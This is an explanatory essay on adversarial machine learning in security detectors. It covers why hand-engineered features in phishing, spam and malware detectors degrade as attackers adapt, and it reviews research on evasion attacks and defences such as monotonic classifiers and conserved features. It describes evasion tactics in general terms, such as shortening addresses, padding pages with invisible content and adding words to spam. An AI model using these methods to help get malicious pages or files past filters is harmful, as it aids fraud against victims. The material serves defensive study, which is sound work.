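# Why hand-engineered features in security detectors lose accuracy as attackers adapt, and whether learned visual features hold up better

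## What is a hand-engineered feature, and why is it said to stop working?

Spam filters, phishing detectors and malware scanners are all detectors, which are programs that label an item, such as an email, a web page or a program file, as malicious or benign. A detector cannot observe the sender's intentions, so it relies on features, which are properties of the item that it can measure. Examples include the length of a web address, the age of a web domain and the presence of a certain phrase in an email.

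Traditionally, an analyst looks at past attacks, notices what they have in common and writes code that checks for it. The properties this code measures are called hand-engineered features. To get learned features, the designer instead gives a model raw data (the characters of an address, the bytes of a file, the pixels of a screenshot), with each example labeled as malicious or harmless. Training then adjusts the model until it responds to patterns that separate the two groups.

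Hand-engineered features are often said to become less accurate over time because attackers learn what detectors measure and change it. Defenders then have to find something new to measure. Some researchers add that features learned from the appearance of a page or file avoid this problem. This argument combines several claims, and a small example makes them easier to separate.

### A toy phishing detector

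In a phishing attack, an attacker puts up a page that looks like the login page of a bank or webmail provider, sends out links to it, and collects the passwords people type in. Suppose a detector checks four things about a page, adds up points, and flags the page at 5 points or more. Here is how it scores a fake bank login page and the legitimate website of a bakery that opened last week.

| Feature | Points | Fake bank page | New bakery site |
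|---|---|---|---|
| Odd URL (web address) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Form that sends data to another domain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mostly external links | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Domain under 30 days old | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 2 |

Each feature has a reason behind it. Zhang, Hong and Cranor (2007), in *CANTINA*, observed that criminals often copy a real site's page and alter it so that the victim's data goes to them. The copy tends to keep its links to the real site, so most of those links lead to a different domain from the fake page's own. Many phishers also register a domain only a few days before sending their emails.

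The detector's threshold is 5, so it flags any site that scores 5 or more. No single feature is worth that much, but any two together are, except the pair worth 2 points each. The bakery's site is currently below the threshold. If the bakery adds a newsletter form that sends addresses to an outside mailing company, its site will score 5 and the detector will flag it, even though the business is honest.

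Real detectors have worked in much this way. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, adds up the scores of all the rules that an email triggers and, by default, marks the email as spam if the total reaches 5.0. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes this setting as "quite aggressive" and suited to a single user. CANTINA, the phishing detector that Zhang and colleagues built, used a weighted sum of eight checks. One searched Google for the most distinctive words on a page and looked for the page's own domain among the results. Another tested whether the domain was at most 12 months old.

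To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues ran every check on 100 phishing pages and 100 legitimate ones. They subtracted the percentage of legitimate pages a check flagged from the percentage of phishing pages it flagged, and weighted each check in proportion to the difference. Domain age flagged 87% of the phishing pages and 30% of the legitimate ones, a difference of 57 points. The differences for all the checks added up to 317 points, so domain age got a weight of 0.18. The weights came from data, but people had chosen all eight things to measure. Many detectors that use machine learning still rely on hand-engineered features in this sense.

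### Two error rates and a threshold

The detection rate is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but also lowers the detection rate. The toy detector flags every page on the web, phishing or benign, at a threshold of 0 and none at 11.

In practice, the false positive rate is the tighter constraint. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than missed spam, because for most people losing a real email is the worse mistake. For phishing, Divakaran and Oest, who wrote from experience at the security company Trustwave and at PayPal, put the rate that industry usually expects at about 1 in 1,000 in *Phishing Detection Leveraging Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022).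 At that rate, someone who opens 100 legitimate pages a day would get one false warning every ten days, compared with ten a day at a rate of 1 in 10.

Many published results look less impressive by that standard. In a later test, CANTINA flagged 89 of 100 phishing pages and 1 of 100 legitimate ones. That false positive rate is ten times the industry figure of 1 in 1,000, and a sample of 100 legitimate pages is too small to establish a rate that low anyway. The legitimate page it flagged resembled the bakery's, with a fairly new domain, a form asking for personal data and many dots in its address. Losing accuracy can also mean raising more false alarms, because a detector whose features have weakened can keep its detection rate up by lowering its threshold. A detection rate is therefore of little use without a false positive rate.

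### The argument as four claims

The case against hand-engineered features, and for learned visual ones, comes to this:

1. Attackers find out what a detector measures.
2. They can change it cheaply.
3. Defenders need longer to replace a feature than attackers need to defeat it.
4. Features learned from appearance are harder for attackers to change.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Attackers might know exactly what a detector measures but be unable to change it without ruining the fraud, so the knowledge wouldn't help them. They might be able to change it easily, but if defenders found a replacement overnight, the detector would lose accuracy only briefly. Hand-engineered features could also lose accuracy as claimed, while learned visual features lose it just as fast if images are also easy to alter.

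These claims also need different kinds of evidence. Showing that attackers discover features requires evidence of what real attackers do. Testing whether features are easy to change means measuring how much money, effort or how many victims attackers lose by changing them. The claim about speed requires timing both attackers and defenders. The claim about appearance requires a comparison in which attackers try as hard to evade the visual detector as the hand-engineered one. Otherwise, a new type of detector will look durable whatever its features are, because few criminals have encountered it.

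Researchers usually make this argument in the opening pages of a paper that presents a new detector. In *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced PhishIntention, which uses a screenshot to recognise which brand a page appears to belong to and whether it asks for a password. They wrote that the phishing pages used to train ordinary classifiers go out of date very quickly, because phishing kits (ready-made packages for putting up fake pages) keep evolving and attackers largely automate the production of pages. They called the result a "never-ending cat-and-mouse game". They therefore looked for something that stays the same, which is that a phishing page has to resemble its target to deceive people.

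Four years later, *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) opened with a similar complaint. Its detector runs a small language model over a page's source code. The paper noted that security companies still favour feature-based models because these models are light enough to check millions of addresses a day. But the feature sets become outdated or unavailable, or attackers exploit them. Updating a model then requires new detection rules and a new collection of labelled pages, and the delay lets new campaigns through.

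The two papers agree that hand-engineered features become outdated, but they disagree about whether visual features are the remedy. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh say companies rarely deploy screenshot-based detectors at scale because of the resources needed to process images and "the ease with which adversaries can manipulate visual elements."

In *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites*, Shaikh (2026) contrasted the features an attacker can easily change with those an attacker has reason to keep. A domain name is "free to change", and an attacker can regenerate a page's HTML, the code that describes it to the browser, in minutes. A brand's logo, colours and login form rarely change, and the attacker has good reason to copy them faithfully. Shaikh conceded that a generic login form with no logo gives a visual model very little to go on. The paper's detector reached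 92% accuracy with a false positive rate of 8.1%, about eighty times the industry figure. Its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages, so the result doesn't show how long the features would keep working once phishers tried to evade them.

None of these introductions is strong evidence for the argument. They were written to motivate new detectors, and they largely assume that attackers find out what a given detector measures. They do show that the view is common and still current. *CANTINA* noted in 2007 that attackers may be able to design their pages around such checks. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) repeats the point about rules that "require frequent manual updates", and Divakaran and Oest thought that any detector's list of features is probably incomplete at any given moment.

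*Know Your Phish* (2015) still favors features chosen by people. It recommends that an adaptable feature set be independent of the particular training examples, "preferably defined manually with motivated reasons", and able to resist attackers who adjust to it. The concern is that features drawn from the training data can give too much weight to a word like "paypal" because many of the collected phishing pages imitated PayPal. A detector built that way is weak against pages that imitate something new, such as a parcel service. On this view, an expert who understands why phishing pages have a certain property may choose features that stay useful longer than those a model learns from past examples.

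### Adaptation and concept drift

A detector can also lose accuracy without any attacker having studied it. The general term is concept drift, which *Learn to Adapt* (2022) defines as occurring when the data a detector receives in use differs from its training data in a way that moves the true boundary between the classes. Two quantities can change: P(X), the mix of items that arrive, where X stands for an item's features, and P(y | X), the probability that an item with those features is malicious. Suppose thousands of honest shops start using outside companies for their newsletters and payments. Forms that send data to another domain become more common, which changes P(X), and they become a weaker sign of phishing, which changes P(y | X), so the toy detector becomes less accurate.

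Adaptation is the narrower case in which attackers change something because of what detectors measure. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it from ordinary drift by three criteria: only the malicious items change; the change depends on the particular detector in use, since the attacker has probed it first; and the change is aimed at defeating that detector, so it counts only if performance falls. These criteria define adaptation but don't show how often real drift meets them, because they tested their method on data streams in which they had simulated the attacker.

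The definition is hard to apply. Suppose phishers move their pages to a free website-building service. The service's domain is many years old, so each page no longer gets the 2 points for a young domain. The phishers may have moved because they knew that detectors check domain age, or only because the service was free. In both cases, a dated collection of pages would show that the malicious pages changed, the honest ones didn't, and accuracy fell. The collection alone can't show whether the change depended on the detector. A falling accuracy curve is therefore consistent with the complaint about hand-engineered features but doesn't prove it.

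The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on fresh data handles ordinary drift reasonably well, at least until the next change, but an adapting attacker will probe the retrained detector in turn. Retraining stops helping altogether when an attacker imitates benign items so well that malicious and benign ones overlap completely on the measured features, a case Sethi and Kantardzic described, following earlier work by Kantchelian and colleagues. If the fake bank page's score falls to 2, with only its young domain counting against it, the toy detector cannot distinguish it from the bakery page, however the points are reassigned or the threshold is set. The defender then needs a new feature. This is the strict sense in which a set of features stops working; before this point, the features have only become weaker evidence.

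### Learned and visual

The argument for "learned visual features" combines two independent properties. A feature is visual if the detector computes it from an image, whether a screenshot of a page or a picture made from a file's bytes. It is learned if training produced it.

Hand-engineered visual features have been used for a long time. One of CANTINA's eight checks compared the images on a page with nine stored company logos and flagged the page if a logo appeared on a domain that the company didn't own. This check flagged 37% of the phishing pages and none of the legitimate ones. Other early systems matched screenshots by their colours, or found logos with SIFT, a fixed algorithm for finding distinctive points in an image. *PhishSnap* (2025) describes a browser tool that still takes this approach. It uses a perceptual hash, which is a fixed formula, to reduce a page's appearance to a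 64-bit signature, and compares that with the signatures of real login pages.

Learned features that aren't visual are just as common. URLNet is a neural network that takes in the characters of a web address, and PhishLang works from source code. With a network like URLNet, experts don't have to list features, but the attacker still writes most of the address, so Divakaran and Oest considered such models easy to evade. Liu and colleagues also listed URLNet among the classifiers whose training data goes stale. In their account, protection comes from detecting resemblance to a brand, not from learning itself.

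VisualPhishNet and PhishIntention both use learned visual features. VisualPhishNet learned from example screenshots to judge how alike two pages look. But both systems are also reference-based, meaning they keep a list of well-known brands with their real domains and flag a page that looks like one of the brands but sits on another domain. If such a detector stays accurate for years, the reason might be the learning, the use of images, or the brand list and the hand-written domain check.

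## Which features can an attacker change cheaply?

Knowing what a detector measures helps an attacker only if changing it costs less than the attack would earn. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious items but not innocent ones. The adversary receives a fixed gain for getting a malicious item past the classifier, but each alteration has a cost. That cost need not be money. For example, a spammer might disguise an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

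The attacker's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the item labelled benign, and to make them only if they cost less than the gain. Suppose a detector adds up points, and changing feature i costs W_i and lowers the score by d_i. The attacker then picks the set of features with the smallest total W_i whose total d_i brings the score under the threshold.

### The toy detector with prices

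Suppose a phishing page that gets through is worth 10 to the phisher, and the toy detector's four features cost this much to change:

| Feature | Points | Cost to change |
|---|---|---|
| Odd URL | 3 | 1 |
| Form that sends data to another domain | 3 | 2 |
| Mostly external links | 2 | 1 |
| Domain under 30 days old | 2 | 20 |

The fake bank page scores 10 and must score below 5 to evade detection. Changing the URL and the form lowers the score to 4 at a cost of 3, which leaves the phisher with a net gain of 7.

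Finding the cheapest combination takes some care. The URL and the links give the most points per unit of cost, but changing those two leaves a score of exactly 5, which the detector still flags. Changing the form as well would raise the total cost to 4, one more than necessary. With thousands of features, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem. Dalvi and colleagues proved that solving it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This is not much of an obstacle in practice, because rounding the scores let them use a much faster method. They needed less than 5 milliseconds on average to disguise a spam email by adding words.

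The defender could raise the points for a young domain from 2 to 5. The phisher can then spend 4 to remove every cheap signal, but the page still scores 5. An older domain costs 20, twice what the page is worth, so the phisher can't evade the detector at a profit. But the bakery and every other honest site less than 30 days old now score 5 too, so the detector flags them all. CANTINA's domain-age check flagged many legitimate pages for the same reason.

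This protection also lasts only while an old domain stays expensive. A phisher who can put five pages on one old domain pays 4 per page. Changing the URL and the links costs 2 more and lowers each page's score to 3 points, so a page worth 10 gets past the detector for a total of 6. A free website builder with an old domain would cut the cost further. A phisher whose page is worth 25 because it targets richer victims could pay 22 for all three changes and still make a profit.

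### One round of the game, and many

Dalvi and colleagues ran the game on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. Their classifier was naive Bayes, then a standard method for detecting spam. It treats each word as separate evidence and adds up the evidence. The classifier missed 94 of the spam emails before any attack, and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each email.

They then built a classifier that anticipates this. For each email that looks legitimate, it works out which spam emails the adversary would have disguised to look identical, and includes their probability when deciding whether the email is spam. Under attack, this version missed 93 spam emails and flagged no legitimate ones, while plain naive Bayes had flagged two legitimate emails. The defence worked less well when the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, missing 164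 spam emails compared with 408 for plain naive Bayes.

The good results depend on strong assumptions. The adversary and the classifier's designer know each other's costs and gains, and the adversary also knows the trained model. The adversary assumes the classifier is naive, while the designer correctly assumes the adversary will choose the lowest-cost disguise. Nobody has tampered with the training data. Dalvi and colleagues thought complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, but they expected each side to be able to make a rough guess.

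When the attacker and the classifier took repeated turns, the game never settled, and the classifier's performance alternated between two levels. The attacker adds words typical of legitimate email to spam, so the retrained classifier stops counting those words as signs of legitimate email. The attacker then switches to other words. Once the original words become rare in spam again, the next classifier counts them as signs of legitimate email, and the attacker goes back to them. In this simulation, at least, neither side needed new techniques, and the attacker just rotated through a set of easy changes.

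### Evading a detector without seeing its weights

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Their attacker can only submit items and see whether the detector flags them. Like the toy detector, theirs is linear, meaning it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. They asked how many such queries the attacker needs to find an evasion that takes nearly the least possible effort.

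The answer is a polynomial number. It grows as some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the detector's description, and not exponentially. How close the attacker gets to the cheapest evasion depends on the features:

- If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any small ε chosen in advance.
- If the features are yes-or-no properties that all cost the same to change, the attacker can find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum.

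Continuous features are easier for an attacker because the attacker can infer their relative weights. Near the boundary between "malicious" and "benign", the more weight a feature has, the less it has to change to flip the verdict. Comparing the change needed for each feature gives the relative weights, and the evasion that takes the least effort then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

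Yes-or-no features have no such distances. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to understand the whole detector. They can start from an item that passes and keep making it more like the intended attack, as long as it still passes. Lowd and Meek showed that a suitable search of this kind ends with an item that differs from the intended attack by at most twice the minimum number of features. This guarantee assumes that all changes are equally hard, so it doesn't cover the toy detector. But the toy detector has only four features, so a phisher could try all 16 combinations.

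To see what "polynomial" meant in practice, they trained two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and simulated the attack. With a list of 1,000 common words to add or remove, the attacker needed a median of about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the evasions changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and none changed over 50% more. But in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the search couldn't start because the attacker never found a first change that flipped the verdict.

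Lowd and Meek noted that an attacker who knows something about spam could manage with far fewer test emails. Their theorem also assumes that the attacker can query the detector without penalty, knows which features exist and can produce any combination of them, and that the detector stays the same throughout. A defender can try to break these assumptions. For example, Microsoft runs many of its antivirus models in the cloud, so an attacker who tests malware against them risks showing the company the next attack.

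### Features the attack depends on

The best feature for a defender would be one that no attacker could change without breaking the attack. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for such features in malicious PDFs. They called a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. A malicious PDF often needs a script that runs when someone opens the file, so the part of the file's structure that holds the script is likely to be conserved, but the presence of an author's name is not.

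Conserved features, the ones an attack can't do without, were rare in the three PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues studied. They found 8 among roughly 6,000 features in one detector, 7 among about 1,000 in another and 4 among 135 in the third. A classifier that used only the first detector's 8 withstood an automated attack that inserted, deleted and swapped parts of 100 malicious files while checking that each still worked. But it was poor at detecting ordinary malware, missing 11% of undisguised malicious files at a false positive rate of 4%. A conserved feature may be just as common in harmless files, since harmless PDFs contain scripts too.

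Attackers could evade even these features. Another attack wrote the names of key elements in an equivalent notation that the PDF format allows but one detector's feature-extraction code failed to recognise. It defeated the classifier built only on that detector's conserved features every time. The files still worked as before, so the attack had kept the conserved property and changed only its measured value. The toy detector has a similar weakness. It checks whether the form sends the victim's password to another domain, but a phisher can receive the password in other ways.

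Conserved features were more useful as a guide to training. Tong and colleagues simulated an attacker who could change anything except the conserved features, added the resulting disguised examples to the training data, and repeated the process. This raised the share of test files on which the first detector withstood the automated attack from 16% to 87%, compared with 62% when the simulated attacker could also change the conserved features. The retraining slightly reduced detection at extremely low false positive rates, where a practical detector has to operate.

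### Spreading the weight evenly

A defender with no conserved features to rely on can instead try to make the attacker change more of the easily changed features. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin checks an app for strings such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains, then adds up the learned weights of the strings it finds.

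Changing K yes-or-no features can lower a linear detector's score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. If a few weights are very large, a few changes can be enough to evade detection. Demontis and colleagues therefore limited the size of every weight during training, which forced the detector to spread its reliance across many features. The largest weight fell from about 2.5 to 0.5.

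They tested both versions against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, with the false positive rate held at 1%. Changing two features cut the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, while the even-weighted version fell that far only after 15 changes. Without an attack, the even-weighted version detected slightly less than the ordinary one. It also had to keep using many features, some of them redundant, while an ordinary detector could drop most of them.

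The toy detector illustrates the loss of accuracy. If all four features are worth 2.5 points each and the threshold stays at 5, the phisher must change three features instead of two, which raises the lowest cost of evasion from 3 to 4. But any two signals are now enough to flag a site, including a young domain and mostly external links, which together used to score only 4. A new, honest site that links mainly to other sites therefore becomes a false positive.

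Evening out the weights also doesn't account for one feature being 20 times as hard to change as another. Demontis and colleagues considered giving more weight to the features that are hardest to manipulate, but thought these might be very difficult to identify. They tested a version restricted to the part of an app where attackers can add entries but not easily remove them, and it detected significantly less malware when there was no attack. With enough changes, the disguised malware became almost identical to harmless apps on every measured feature, so only new features could have helped.

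### Monotonic classifiers

Many features are cheap to change in only one direction. Malware can easily open extra files that it doesn't need, but ransomware can't easily stop opening the files it encrypts. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector of malicious Windows programs around this asymmetry. They went through the features of an earlier detector and judged which way an attacker could push each of them:

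| Property of the program | Cheap for the attacker | Hard for the attacker | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported library functions | Adding unused ones | Removing needed ones | Kept |
| Files opened, written or deleted | Adding pointless operations | Removing needed ones | Kept |
| Signature from a trusted company | Removing it | Obtaining it | Kept, with its absence as the warning sign |
| Network addresses contacted | Changing them to others | Nothing | Dropped |

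They then trained a monotonic classifier, one whose score can never fall when a feature's value rises. They defined every feature so that an attacker can easily raise its value but not lower it. These easy changes can therefore never make a file look less suspicious, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and makes any number of them.

Incer and colleagues had to drop 5 of the 13 categories of features, and their monotonic classifier could no longer treat an easily added feature as evidence that a file was benign. Trained on older files and tested on newer ones, it detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Flagging a file if either classifier flagged it recovered most of the difference. One such pair detected 73% at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier, which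 easy changes couldn't defeat, contributed 56 of those 73 percentage points, but an attacker could still evade the detections that made up the other 17.

Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. Its monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both. One of the monotonic models blocked malware that no other model caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures because some malware authors impersonate real businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. Incer and colleagues had assumed that attackers could not obtain a trusted signature, although they trusted only signers on a hand-checked list of well-known ones. The guarantee depends on judging correctly which features attackers can easily change.

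Designers can also easily misjudge which way an attacker can move a feature. A phisher can lower the toy detector's score by adding internal links, because "mostly external links" measures a proportion. The detector therefore isn't monotonic in what the phisher adds, even though it awards only positive points. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, warned against a common malware feature for the same reason. The feature records how often each byte value occurs in a program's readable text, and attackers who can't remove text can still dilute it by adding more. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand that are hard to lower without a program's source code. Someone who rents malware may not have the source code, but its author does and can lower these features more easily.

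Gimenez and colleagues also proved that monotonicity is less restrictive than it seems. If a given set of changes can never push a detector's verdict from "malicious" to "benign", one can always re-encode the detector's features to make it monotonic without altering any verdict. Robustness of this kind therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, provided that an accurate robust detector exists, but the proof doesn't show how to find one.

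Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, seem to have found a way to stop attackers from hiding Android malware by adding harmless strings. A linear detector sums its evidence, so a hundred harmless strings can outweigh one damning string. Their detector, MalSets, uses a learned text model to turn each string in an app into a list of numbers. For each measurement derived from these numbers, it keeps only the largest value that any string produces. Adding strings can never lower this maximum, and the final scoring step is monotonic, so added strings can't lower the app's malware score. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded MalSets, and its accuracy on unaltered apps matched the best existing detectors. However, the attacks they tested could only add material to an app, not remove or disguise existing code.

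### Hidden and randomised features

The defences so far are designed for an attacker who knows the features. Keeping the features secret can also make evasion harder, because the attacker wastes effort on changes that don't matter. In *Building Robust Phishing Detection System*, Lee, Ye and colleagues gave half of the phishing pages the same values as legitimate pages for the detector's 20 most influential features. The detector's score, which combines the share of phishing pages it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, fell from 0.991 to 0.891, where 1 is perfect. Copying 20 random features made little difference.

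Lee and colleagues therefore trained several versions of the detector, adding random noise to a different selection of features in each, so that each version relied most on different features. The system either picks a version at random or combines the votes of all of them. The voting system performed close to the original detector when there was no attack. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, went further and hid the features themselves. Their method combines randomly selected original features into new ones that the attacker hasn't seen. When they applied it to 13 published detectors, the loss of accuracy without an attack was statistically negligible.

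Secrecy seems worth such small losses, but it protects the detector only while it lasts. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian argued that an attacker who knew the new features must already have broken into the organisation, and would have no need to phish its employees. But an attacker can also learn about the detector by testing pages on it. Hiding features or randomising verdicts makes this probing harder, because Lowd and Meek's theorem no longer applies, but not impossible. Demontis and colleagues suggested retraining often to keep attackers' knowledge out of date, which adds to the defender's work.

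Randomness can also make a false alarm intermittent without eliminating it. Suppose the toy detector tosses a coin for each page to decide whether a young domain counts for 2 points or 5. The phisher who spends 3 on the URL and the form now gets through half the time, for an average profit of 2 instead of 7. The legitimate bakery is also flagged half the time.

Some randomised detectors come with a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri and Nicolazzo, 2026) had a malware detector classify many copies of a program, each with some features randomly removed or blurred, and took a majority vote. If the majority is large, a limited change to the program can't overturn it. Gimenez and colleagues objected to earlier guarantees of this type, arguing that malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. Nobody looks at the inside of a program file, so a heavily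 altered one can work as well as the original.

### Does it matter who chose the feature?

In the models of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek, an attacker's success depends on what each change costs, how far it moves the score and what a successful attack is worth. The calculation does not include whether a person designed the feature or a training process learned it, so a learned feature that costs 1 to change is as weak as a hand-engineered one with the same cost and weight.

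Whether a feature is hand-engineered or learned could still matter indirectly, if analysts or training processes were better at finding features that are hard for attackers to change. Ordinary training favours whatever separated malicious from honest items in the past, whether or not it is hard to change, and some of the best signals exist only because attackers made no effort to avoid them. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick the 8 most useful features for their first PDF detector, only 3 of them were conserved. An analyst who lists what past attacks had in common can make the same mistake.

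Tong and colleagues also compared the conserved features chosen by an expert, which were those involving JavaScript, with the set their own algorithm found. On the first detector, 100% of the test files withstood the attack after retraining with the expert's features, compared with 87% with the algorithm's. On the second detector, the algorithm's features did better, with 100% compared with 53%. MalSets uses both approaches. People decided which kinds of strings to extract, and a model learned how to represent them. The protection against added content comes from how the detector combines them.

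In an image, what a person sees can be harder for an attacker to change than what a detector measures. Gimenez and colleagues gave the example of a spam email that carries a bank's logo to look genuine. Removing the logo would make the email less convincing, but a slight alteration might stop the filter from recognising it without the reader noticing.

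## How well do feature-based detectors withstand laboratory attacks?

In a laboratory attack, researchers prepare malicious items meant to get past a trained detector and count how many it still flags. The test can show that an attacker with a certain kind of access could evade that detector, but not how often criminals do this or whether it is profitable, because the researchers have no victims and steal no money. The result also depends heavily on how much the researchers assume the attacker knows and on whether they require the altered items to work.

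### What the attacker knows

| Attacker's knowledge | Usual name | What a phisher could do against the toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| The features, the points and the threshold | White-box | Calculate the cheapest evasion before putting up a page |
| Some of the features | Grey-box | Change those and hope that it's enough |
| Only the detector's answers to submitted items | Black-box | Submit versions of the page until one passes |
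| Nothing specific, and no answers | Also black-box | Imitate honest sites and hope for the best |

An attacker who can query a detector learns more from scores than from verdicts alone. If a fake bank page's score falls from 10 to 7, the phisher learns that the last change helped, even though the verdict is still "phishing". PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, gave anyone who submitted a file the probability that it was malicious. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a case study of PDFrate, noted that most successful attacks reported until then had assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

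Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, argued that typical phishers have partial knowledge of the detector they face. They can read research papers and guess which features are popular, but they seldom have the model, and probing it takes effort. Researchers who cracked a phishing filter running on the user's own computer needed more than 24 hours of queries, and retraining the filter could have made that work useless. Most phishing attempts fail even when the page evades detection, so evasion is worthwhile only if it takes little effort.

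### Changing the numbers or changing the page

A detector converts an item, such as a web page, into a row of feature values and then classifies the row. In a feature-table attack, researchers edit these values directly, looking for a change that makes the detector label the row benign. In a real-object attack, they have to produce a working phishing page that the detector labels benign.

Turning the edited row back into a page is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) explained in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that there is no one-to-one mapping from an edited row (x + δ) to a real object. A researcher can change a page's domain age from three days to ten years in the row, but a phisher would have to buy a ten-year-old domain. For many models, researchers can also calculate which small change to the numbers lowers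 the score fastest. This calculation usually does not work for real pages, so the attacker has to search among changes that keep the page realistic.

Real changes also have side effects. Suppose a phishing page sits on an old domain and links mostly to its own files. The toy detector gives it 3 points for its odd URL and 3 for its form, for a total of 6. Removing the odd URL in a feature table lowers the score to 3, and the page passes. On the real page, the phisher might replace the URL with one from a link-shortening service. If the detector doesn't follow the redirect, it treats the shortener's domain as the page's own and counts the links to the phisher's files as external. That adds 2 points, bringing the score to 5, and the detector still flags the page.

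For these reasons, feature-table attacks tend to make detectors look weaker than they are. Lee and colleagues' test with copied feature values was one such attack. Real-object attacks can also mislead if nobody checks that the altered item still works. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), existing attacks that altered real network traffic lacked this check.

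Yuan and colleagues partly defended the older experiments by noting that an attacker who has broken into the device running a detector can overwrite the feature values directly, without needing a page that matches them. Such an attack is possible but takes much more effort, and an ordinary phisher seems to have little reason to attempt it.

### The same phishing detectors under both kinds of attack

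Yuan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against 18 phishing detectors. The detectors used 57 hand-chosen features, 35 from the page's address and 22 from its HTML, with some using one group and some using both. The researchers trained each detector 50 times on different random selections from one of two collections of pages, δPhish and Zenodo, and then altered 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught.

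Their cheapest attacker can't query the detector and knows only that such detectors often measure the length of the address and the proportion of internal links. The attacker shortens the address and alters the links, which takes about a dozen lines of code. The other attackers go after the same kinds of features but edit the values themselves, either keeping them consistent with a page that could exist or setting them freely. For the detectors that used all 57 features, the average detection rates were:

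| What the attacker changed | Random forest, δPhish | Random forest, Zenodo | Logistic regression, δPhish | Logistic regression, Zenodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 97% | 86% | 98% |
| The real address and page | 77% | 94% | 36% | 32% |
| Feature values, kept plausible | 86% | 21% | 32% | 6% |
| Feature values, set freely | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much like the toy detector, while a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. The random forests still caught most of the phishing when real pages were altered, although the last row alone would suggest that all four detectors were useless. The gap between plausible edits to the feature values and real changes to the pages was widest on Zenodo, where the edits cut the random forest's detection rate to 21% but the real changes cut it only to 94%. On δPhish, the real changes did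 more damage than the plausible edits. Yuan and colleagues had to predict how a shortened address would affect dozens of other features, and they acknowledged that their predictions didn't exactly match what happened.

They concluded that the attack that takes the least effort had not affected the random forest on Zenodo, since the drop in its average detection rate from 97% to 94% could easily be chance (p = 0.22). That seems too generous, because the standard deviation of the detection rate across the 50 training runs rose from about 1 percentage point to 17. Since the average was 94% and no run can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means that at least a few runs had very low detection rates. A company that deploys a detector uses the result of one training run, so it could end up with one of these.

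A blind attack can also make phishing pages easier to detect. On δPhish, a random forest that used only the address caught 56% of the phishing pages before the attack and 84% after it, probably because it treated link-shortening services as a warning sign.

*Multi-SpacePhish* is best known for reporting in its abstract that detection can fall from 95% to 0 when an attacker changes the page and the feature values at the same time. Its detailed results show that adding a large amount of invisible content to the page was enough to cause this drop on δPhish for the random forest that used only HTML. One of the feature-value changes that Yuan and colleagues combined with it had no effect on its own. The result is therefore more worrying than the abstract suggests, because a phisher could achieve it without breaking into anything, and visitors would see the same page as before.

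The attack's effect also depends on the dataset. The same invisible content cut the detection rate of the random forest with all 57 features from 95% to 4% on δPhish, but only from 97% to 96% on Zenodo. The difference seems to come from how much the address alone revealed. A random forest using only the address caught 98% of phishing pages on Zenodo, so HTML features added little there. On δPhish it caught only 45%, so the full detector relied mostly on the HTML features that the attack made ineffective.

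### Addresses made to look like the real thing

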